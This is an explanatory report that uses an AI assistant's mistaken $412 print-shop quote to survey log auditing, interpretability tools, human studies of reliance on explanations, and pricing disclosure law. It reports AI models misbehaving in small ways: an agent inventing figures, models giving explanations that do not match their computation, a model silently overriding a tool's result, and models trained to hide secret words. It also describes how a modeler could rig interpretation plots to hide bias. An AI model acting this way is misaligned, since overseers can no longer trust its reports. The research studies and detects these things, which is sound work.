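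The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and the type of error only about 11% of the time. The length of the logs was part of the problem. The research logs averaged about 287,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels, and some of the software logs were too long for three of the eight models.

Madvil and colleagues, who work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation tools, raised the score to 61.6% on the research logs and 63.8% on the software logs. They used GPT-5.4 to rate each step separately and then assess the run as a whole. When GPT-5.4 read each log all at once, it scored 14.6% and 1.4%. The score is the share of reported errors that matched a labeled error in both location and type, so a method that misses many errors could still score well.

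A person reading a log can likewise check single steps as well as the whole run. In one run, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and made them up. Both checks caught the invented figures. Only the check of single steps revealed a badly formatted tool call, and only the check of the whole run revealed that the agent had searched poorly and kept repeating a failing approach.

Specialists labelled the logs in Who&When and TRAIL, and even they needed around half an hour per log. Neither benchmark measures how well a non-specialist, such as a shop owner, would do the same task.

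### A tool for auditors who don't program

Lucas and colleagues designed LLM-FACETS for people who are responsible for an AI system but don't write code. It is free, runs in a web browser, and has settings for technical experts, experts in a subject such as medicine, and compliance officers. The user enters a question, the documents the model received, and the model's answer, which the tool then scores. It can also have several models evaluate the same answer and show where their evaluations differ.

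One of the tool's scores, called faithfulness, is the share of claims in an answer that the documents support. It doesn't measure whether a stated reason is the real one. It is also easy to misread. In the paper's own example, a score of 0.6 is wrongly described as meaning that three of five claims lack support, when it should be two of five.

The print shop would benefit more from another feature of LLM-FACETS, which colors each token by its probability when the provider returns it. The colors range from dark green for 80% or more to red for under 20%. If the assistant had chosen "412" with a probability of 35%, the number would appear in orange, and the owner could point at it to see alternatives such as 455. The owner would then know that the quote was partly due to bad luck in sampling. This works less well for a model that settles the price in its reasoning text and then copies it into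 the reply, because the copied number can have a high probability even if the original choice did not.

Lucas and colleagues checked the tool's calculations against standard software, but they say they have not run formal studies with subject experts or compliance officers. The compliance officer and the pharmacologist who use the tool in the paper are invented. Both examples begin with the tool already running, and someone with technical skill would have to install it first.

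### Inside a single step

Logs are most useful when an error passes from one step to another. If the cost tool had returned $317 at step 5, the log would have been almost enough to solve the case, because $317 plus 30% is $412.10. The owner could have worked that out with a calculator and then asked why the tool was wrong.

Every step in the log before the reply looks sound. A method with a perfect score on Who&When would identify step 6, which the owner was already asking about. The owner cannot tell from the log whether the emails, the sample quotes or the words "stay competitive" led to the reply, because all of them went into the same call.

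The log contains the text of steps 1 to 5, which the owner needs to rerun step 6 with and without the emails.

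## Studies of what the model computes internally

The print shop's log has one line for the reply that quotes $412, but the model did billions of calculations to produce it, and whoever runs a model can record the intermediate results. Researchers call the lists of numbers that pass through the model's layers activations. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every customer, activations depend on the context. If the customer's emails lowered the price, they did so by changing the activations.

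A model's internal computations are hard to interpret. Researchers first tried to work out what each of a model's neurons, its smallest computing units, responds to. Most neurons respond to many unrelated words and ideas, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second program to find recurring patterns of activity across many neurons, called features. One feature might be active when the text is about Texas, and another when a number ends in 6. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

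Researchers can test their interpretation of a feature with an intervention, which means changing the feature's strength while the model is running and seeing whether the answer changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. Features for Texas were active, although the prompt didn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model had therefore worked out the state as an intermediate step, though it also used a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

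### How the model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. They found two main calculations running in parallel:

| Calculation | What the model combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A sum near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | A sum ending in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

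The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the features active during the calculation were the same ones as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately, as training adjusted its weights. The hint experiments also found stated reasons that didn't match what had influenced the answer, but this study shows what the model did instead.

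The interventions confirmed most of this account. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the last-digit calculation broke down, the rough-size calculation stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it were adding 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The two calculations are therefore largely separate, but nobody has fully explained how they produce a particular digit.

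The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 was also active where the addition wasn't written out as a sum, in a table of a business's monthly costs and in a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Swapping the feature for one that combines two 9s changed the model's answer from 1995 to 1998. A model could plausibly use the same features when it works out a price, although neither example involved a markup such as 350 × 1.30.

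### How an attribution graph is built

The researchers found these calculations with an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to an answer and by how much. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

1. Train a replacement for part of the model that uses features instead of neurons. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
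2. Run the prompt and record which features are active. For Haiku, the average was about 235 per token.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer.
4. Remove the features and connections that had little effect on the answer.
5. Name the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Test the resulting account with interventions on the original model.

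The calculation in the third step is a multiplication:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

To use invented numbers, if the feature for a number ending in 6 had an activation of 4, and its connection to the feature that combines a 6 and a 9 had a strength of 0.5, it would contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that second feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of all these contributions, and it determines how active the feature is.

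The fourth step typically removes about 90% of the features and loses about 20% of the explanation. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

The replacement is also only an approximation. For a smaller test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. The graph accounts for the difference with "error nodes", contributions that nobody can interpret. When the researchers typed a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

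Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

A mechanism called attention determines which earlier tokens a model takes information from, and the graph does not explain that selection. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but not to anything that explained how the model identified 1945 as correct. This gap would matter a great deal to the print shop, because a graph of the $412 quote might likewise show that the number came from an old sample quote without showing why the model used that quote instead of the markup rule.

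### Asking a second model to read the activations

Newer methods produce sentences instead of graphs. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle receives a prompt with a question and placeholder tokens, and software adds the other model's recorded activations at the placeholders. The training set had about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a movie review was positive or which words came next.

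Nobody can look up the correct reading of an activation, so the researchers tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, other researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, where models followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that did not use the model's internals did better than the oracle.

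*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that these oracles' answers were often "vague to the point of being unfalsifiable", and confidently wrong when the researchers pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the nearby text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. For example, an oracle asked about the $412 could recover an email's mention of a rival's $415 price and guess that the email mattered, but the owner could make the same guess from the log.

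An oracle can also miss something that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, so an answer that omits the emails doesn't rule them out.

Repeating the question helps identify which answers are reliable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that single answers about the secret words were right 46.6% of the time. Answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on were right 94.3% of the time, but only about a fifth of the cases reached that level of agreement. They also point out that in many settings a person can learn just as much by reading the model's reasoning text.

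### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair is a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Its training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate copies, and the researchers report the accuracy as follows:

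score = 1 − (error of the copy / error from always guessing the average activation)

The Anthropic researchers' NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

A high score doesn't prove that a description is true. Suppose an NLA wrote, "The customer mentioned a rival's price, so the model is going lower." The first half might be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the score wouldn't show whether the second half, which the owner cares about, is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection and contrasts the score with an intervention, which tests what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that nothing in the training forces the descriptions to be faithful. The score is still the main criterion NLA users apply, according to *Train the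 Model, Not the Reader* (2026).

The Anthropic researchers checked some of their findings with other methods. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. A shop's AI assistant could ignore a correct calculator in the same way, and the owner could spot that without an NLA by comparing the tool's result with the reply in the log.

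In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it replied. Researchers then found the likely cause in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A business deploying the model could not have searched for this cause because it would not have had the training data.

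### Invented details and the test closest to a price

NLAs make up a lot of what they write. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for other companies' open models. For each NLA, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of its claims. When a passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a similar NLA that the researchers trained themselves produced a description with three different names, all wrong.

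Yet the descriptions contained a lot of real information. A model given only a description from one of the released NLAs could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. These checks compare descriptions with the text the model read, so they don't measure how often an NLA correctly describes the model's reasons.

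It is also unclear whether longer training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as the copies became more accurate.

The most relevant test for a business appeared in November 2026, in Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They showed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a 31st with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model got the 31st question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether the square had caused the error. They also gave another model a description from the natural language autoencoder (NLA) and asked it to decide whether the square had misled Qwen3-8B.

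After Bazzani and Mossing improved their NLA in several ways, it made fewer false claims and did better on most of their tests, but it got no better at detecting the square's influence. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in a different situation. They also cite Karvonen and others, who found that several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behavior.

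The owner's question about the emails is of this kind, and rerunning the quote without them is still the direct way to answer it.

### Weights, computing costs and expertise

A deployer that rents a model receives only text, while the activations stay on the provider's servers. The deployer could switch to a model with public weights, run it on its own or rented computers, and record everything. That would help with future quotes, but it wouldn't explain the $412 quote, because a different model could have quoted a different price, or the same price for another reason.

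The computing cost depends on the method. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to train an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the main stage of training an NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, those three jobs would cost about $30, $270 and $1,700, compared with the $43 the print shop lost on the quote.

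A deployer that runs one of the four models with a released NLA could use that NLA instead of training its own. Reading a long conversation would still take a lot of compute, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token in a 10,000-token context would take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer contexts impractical.

Someone also has to interpret the results. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader usually understands an attribution graph within one to two hours, and checking the findings can take longer. Even specialists make mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues first thought the feature that combines a 6 and a 9 marked any sum ending in 5, and they found the mistake only because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers. A feature like "returning customer" can't be tested that completely. An NLA's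 sentences are easier to read, but the reader has to judge which of them to believe.

A business owner can try an NLA in a web browser on Neuronpedia (2026), a public site that also links to code for training one. The NLAs there work with open models, so they can't read the activations of a rented assistant.

### A model that doesn't write from left to right

How much an outsider can see also depends on how a model is built. Most language models write one token at a time, and a person can read the output so far after each token. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google, instead starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until it becomes a reply, so later words can affect earlier ones. In a sentence like "As a returning customer, you pay $412", the model could produce the price first and then change the reason to fit it.

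Between revisions, DiffusionGemma passes along a draft of the text and lists of numbers that people can't read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this hides by estimating the opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of calculations with no readable point in it.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
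|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, which writes one token at a time | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if nobody can read the steps in between | 608,016 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read them | 23,571 |

DiffusionGemma is built on the Gemma 4 model in the first row. Its longest hidden chain is 1.1 times as long as Gemma 4's if the steps in between are readable, and 28.6 times as long if they are not. The higher figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually needs 12 to 16.

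To find out which figure is more accurate, the researchers converted the lists of numbers into tokens and kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position. The model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. When they instead kept every token with a probability above 3%, most of the tokens were guesses at the final text or something close to it. A person could therefore follow much of what passes between revisions. Other models could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's written output as from Gemma 4's.

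Engels and colleagues warn that this result depends on details of the design and training, and that a future model of the same general type could be much harder to interpret. A business that switches models to save money could lose some of its ability to investigate a quote, even if the quality of the answers stayed the same.

### What deployers can expect

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bets in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that within five to ten years researchers will have an "MRI for AI" that reliably diagnoses problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei writes that the company will also try to apply interpretability research commercially, especially in industries where customers value explanations. He gives the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain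 their decisions.

Some of the progress since then supports this view. NLAs replace a graph of hundreds of features with paragraphs of ordinary English, and an AI agent can search and summarize thousands of those paragraphs. A provider already has the weights, chips and specialists, so it could run such a tool for a customer.

The same research gives reasons not to expect a complete account of any one decision. Lindsey and colleagues found several processes contributing to the answer on almost every prompt they studied, and they think only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe a model's workings faithfully. Anthropic's summary of that work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that the model's developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Some researchers now argue that the field should stop aiming for full understanding and judge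 its tools by whether they help with particular safety tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes this view and argues against it.

The pessimists are probably right about single decisions. Specialists with full access to a model have worked for years without fully explaining how it adds 36 and 59, and producing a quote from a price list, a markup rule and four emails is far more complicated. Amodei's MRI would mainly check for general faults, such as a tendency to deceive, and a model could pass it and still quote $412.

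A provider could more realistically offer a tool that suggests a possible cause for the owner to test. The tool might report that features for a rival's price were active just before the model wrote the number, and the owner could then delete the email containing that price and run the quote again. A business that needs a complete explanation of every price would do better with a formula or another model simple enough for a person to read in full.

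## Experiments with people who read explanations

A model that people can read in full still has to help them make better decisions. Suppose an employee at the print shop checks the assistant's quotes before they go out. Researchers would measure how far an explanation helps that employee to:

- predict what the model will quote for a new job
- notice when a quote is wrong
- rely on the model when it is right but not when it is wrong

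Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, but people can also reject an answer that is right. If 95 of a model's 100 quotes are right, an employee who approves them all without looking is right 95% of the time, so a single accuracy figure may not show that nobody is checking. The most useful experiments report people's results separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

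### Estimating apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a pricing model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the model's estimate, and each square foot added $1,000.

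In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model that priced apartments using either two or eight details, with its multipliers either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight details of each apartment, and the two-detail and eight-detail models gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment.

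People who could see the multipliers of the two-detail model were the best at predicting its prices, but on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-detail model with hidden multipliers. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price instead of adjusting it.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the multipliers could have spotted this, but they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see them.

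| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of visible multipliers on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

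The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because pointing out the layout led to larger corrections and removed the disadvantage of seeing the multipliers. Estimating the price first may also have helped in the third experiment, but the researchers changed other parts of the procedure at the same time. A shop could cheaply try both by having its software flag unusual jobs and the employee write down a rough price before looking at the quote.

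Visible multipliers were still useful to the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom test by looking at the model and seeing where it would go wrong. An owner might likewise learn more by studying a pricing formula in advance than by rereading it with every quote.

### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, even when no one asks. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these reasons affect readers. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

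| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

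The best format depends on how often the model is right and on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If Theta were right more than about 57% of the time, people with both an explanation and sources would get more answers right overall than people with sources alone. A shop might still prefer sources alone, because an employee who rejects a correct quote spends a minute checking it, while the wrong quote cost the print shop $43.

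People also have to read the sources, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Some of that gap may exist because careful people open more links. The links in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites other research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. At the print shop, a useful source would be the relevant row of the price list or the cost tool's result, which an employee could compare with the quote in seconds.

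Making people more suspicious of a model may not make them rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less when they used the interface, but how much they relied on the model did not change significantly.

Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. For example, some people saw an answer from Theta that wrongly put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions,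 so differences between the questions may account for part of the effect.

### Length and expressions of doubt

An explanation can seem better just because it is longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. In part of the study, the explanations varied in length and in stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). For one model, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones.

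People were more confident in answers with long explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure", but the difference was not meaningful.

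The models' internal probabilities were much more informative, with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78. The researchers therefore examined the effect of having a model express doubt only when its probability was low. They selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the probability, and people's estimates in those cases were closer to the truth. They didn't run a new experiment in which people saw only matched wording.

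In the parts of the study where people had to answer the questions themselves, matched wording didn't improve their answers. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. Honest expressions of doubt might be more useful in a print shop, where an employee who sees "I am not sure about this price" can look up the cost and calculate the price. If the prompt told the assistant to express doubt in every reply, that doubt would be useless because it would not distinguish good quotes from bad ones.

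### Showing people the reasoning text

That study used older models, whose explanations were not the long reasoning texts that many current models write. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people such texts in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

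| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasons why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Reasoning text seems to have helped people in Palod and colleagues' study recognize right answers without making them worse at rejecting wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without the text, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that it makes people accept more answers whether or not they are right.

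People shown reasons for and against accepted mistakes at the lowest rate. But the improvement over no explanation was only about seven judgments in a hundred, and chance could easily produce a gap that size in groups this small. The format is still worth trying at a shop. An assistant might report that $412 is below the rival's $415 but also below the $455 that the markup rule requires, and the second fact would be reason enough to stop the quote.

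People were poor judges of which texts came from the model's own working. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided reasons helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text, even though a different model had written the one-sided reasons afterwards. Kim and colleagues found a similar misunderstanding when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Many, especially those who knew little about language models, assumed its explanations described how it had reached its answers.

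### Finding a mistake in the steps

The layout of the steps can also affect how well people spot errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in solutions by GPT-5 and showed them to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. When the solution began with a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and reported an error in 19.2% of correct solutions. Yet the planned format was the most popular overall, with 26% of the votes against 22% for the plain steps.

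These percentages rest on few judgments, because each person checked only one problem in each format. People also saw all six versions of that problem, so they could have found some errors by comparing them. Still, the result gives an owner reason to test a format on real quotes instead of asking the staff which one they like. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that people found reasoning text more useful and easier to use when researchers had restructured it for readers, but judged the answers no more accurately.

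Finding a wrong step is easier than telling which step influenced the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could identify the influential step in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They deleted one sentence at a time from reasoning texts and had the model write a later sentence again. They asked 80 people with university degrees which of four deletions had changed the later sentence. People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

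One text was about a man who runs 60-meter sprints. A later sentence gave the length of each sprint, so a reader might expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that mentioned 60 meters. Instead, it changed when the researchers deleted a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. The model could presumably still find the length in the original question. Levy and colleagues measured changes in a later sentence, not in the final answer, so some of the influences that people missed may have been unimportant. But an owner who reads a model's reasoning and points to the line that "must have" caused the discount is making the kind of judgment that these readers got wrong.

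Most people have little practice inspecting a model's reasoning text. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they sometimes or often read the reasoning text. But the paper notes that general users have no established way of inspecting it.

### Displays for conventional pricing models

Many businesses set prices with conventional models that take a table of numbers, such as a customer's age and the value of a car, and return a prediction. Feature attribution, a common way to explain a prediction, divides it among the inputs. In the apartment model, three bathrooms contributed $1,050,000 and 726 square feet contributed $726,000, before the model added a fixed adjustment. *Incremental XAI* (2024) uses a similar display for house prices, with a factor and a "partial price" for each attribute. More complicated models don't multiply each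 input by a fixed number, so tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate the contributions.

Such a display shows how the model uses an input, which may differ from what the reader knows about the market. The apartment model that used eight details subtracted money for extra rooms because it had already counted the bedrooms separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some people took this for a mistake. In a trial run for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), people reading explanations of apartment prices tended to rely on their own ideas about labels such as "crime rate" instead of what the display showed.

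Better labels help people understand explanations. *Pyreal* (2023) compared standard displays of house-price predictions with versions that used readable names and ordinary units. Of the 23 people who said what made the standard displays less useful, 21 had trouble understanding the inputs or their rescaled values. Only 9 people reported confusion about the inputs in the readable versions. A survey, *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes an experiment in which non-experts found SHAP hard to understand at first but informative once they understood it. Both findings concern people's opinions of the displays, and the apartment experiments show that a display can be easy to understand without leading to better decisions.

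Another approach is to explain a price with similar cases, as estate agents do. *Comparables XAI* (2026) tested a system that shows comparable properties and traces how each difference changes the price. The system improved understanding among people without expertise. Five real-estate professionals were also open to using such tools, and one said that "less information makes it easier to compare". A similar system for the print shop could show last month's order for 2,000 flyers at $455 and note anything that differs this time. An employee could then see at once that nothing about the new job justifies $412.

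### Effect plots that hide a bias

A business may also want to know how a model treats one characteristic in general. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as a single input changes. To find its height at age 20, the software sets every customer's age to 20, leaves everything else alone, and averages the model's predictions:

plot(20) = (1 / *n*) × Σᵢ *f*(20, *x*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the model, *x*ᵢ is everything else about customer *i*, and *n* is the number of customers. The calculation includes impossible customers, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of driving experience. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows how someone could exploit this. A second model learns to recognize the impossible customers. The altered system then gives them whatever numbers will flatten the plot, while real customers get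 their original predictions.

In this invented example, the average for customers of all ages is 0.12 claims a year:

| Records with the age set to 20 | Share of records | Original prediction | Altered prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble real 20-year-olds | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Impossible combinations | 50% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Height of the plot at age 20 | | 0.18 | 0.12 |

After the change, the plot shows 20-year-olds as average customers, although the model still predicts 0.20 claims for every real one.

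In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Interpretability*, a 2025 journal paper, Xin and colleagues altered a model that predicted car insurance claims from French data. The plots for the driver's age and the car's value became nearly flat, while most predictions stayed the same. Flattening a plot more completely usually meant changing the predictions for more real customers. They also flattened the plots for age and race in a model that predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. The trick is easier when inputs are strongly related, but it also worked in a simulation with six weakly related inputs.

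The experiment shows what a dishonest modeler could do, but it does not measure how often insurers do it. A plot can also mislead when nobody intends it to. If a rush order raises the price for new customers and lowers it for regular ones, the two effects can cancel out and leave the plot flat.

Huang and Hooker, in an article for the Wharton School, recommend checking the model's outputs for real customers grouped by traits such as age or location. This also suits a business that uses a language model, since an owner can sort past quotes by customer group and compare the markups without reading a plot. If the markups differ, the owner knows which quotes to look at, but the difference doesn't prove bias, because one group may order more rush jobs.

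### From online volunteers to business owners

None of these experiments followed owners checking their own prices with their own money at stake. Most participants were online volunteers who answered a short series of questions for a few dollars. *Pyreal* and *Comparables XAI*, the studies whose participants were most like business users, asked people who worked in real estate for ratings or opinions, but didn't measure whether they set better prices.

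The setting can change people's behavior considerably. Kim and colleagues found that people opened sources 63.8% of the time when researchers watched them and asked them to think aloud, but only 25.8% of the time in the online experiment. An employee who has to approve forty quotes in a morning might open even fewer. Theta and DeepSeek-R1 were wrong on half the questions, whereas a shop's AI assistant may make a mistake once a week. We therefore can't use the percentages in these studies to predict how many bad quotes an employee would miss.

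An owner has one advantage over most of the participants because he or she knows the business. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time without an explanation. But most of these experiments tested only whether people could tell that an answer was wrong, and the print shop's owner already knows that the $412 is wrong.

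## What the law requires a business to explain

So far only the owner has wanted to know where the $412 came from, but a customer, a regulator or a court might ask too. Four legal duties can apply to a price set by AI, and people often confuse them:

- **Disclosure** means telling customers that an algorithm set the price.
- **Explanation** means giving a person the reasons for one decision.
- **Record-keeping** means storing what the system did so that someone can check it later.
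- **Responsibility** means answering for the result, for example by paying for a customer's loss.

A business can meet one of these duties and fail another. For example, a print shop could put a notice about algorithms on every quote and still be unable to explain any of the quotes. Duties to explain mostly concern decisions with serious consequences for a person, such as a refusal of credit, so they would rarely apply to a quote for 2,000 flyers. But the shop, like any business, can be held responsible for what it tells its customers.

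### Telling customers that an algorithm set the price

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act applies to businesses that set prices using an algorithm and personal data and advertise those prices to consumers in the state. According to the law firm Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*, these businesses must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Personal data includes anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or device, so a customer's past emails would probably count.

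Personalized prices can hurt customers as a group even when most of them pay less. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field study by Dubé and Misra in which personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price and reduced consumers' total benefit by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers got a lower price.

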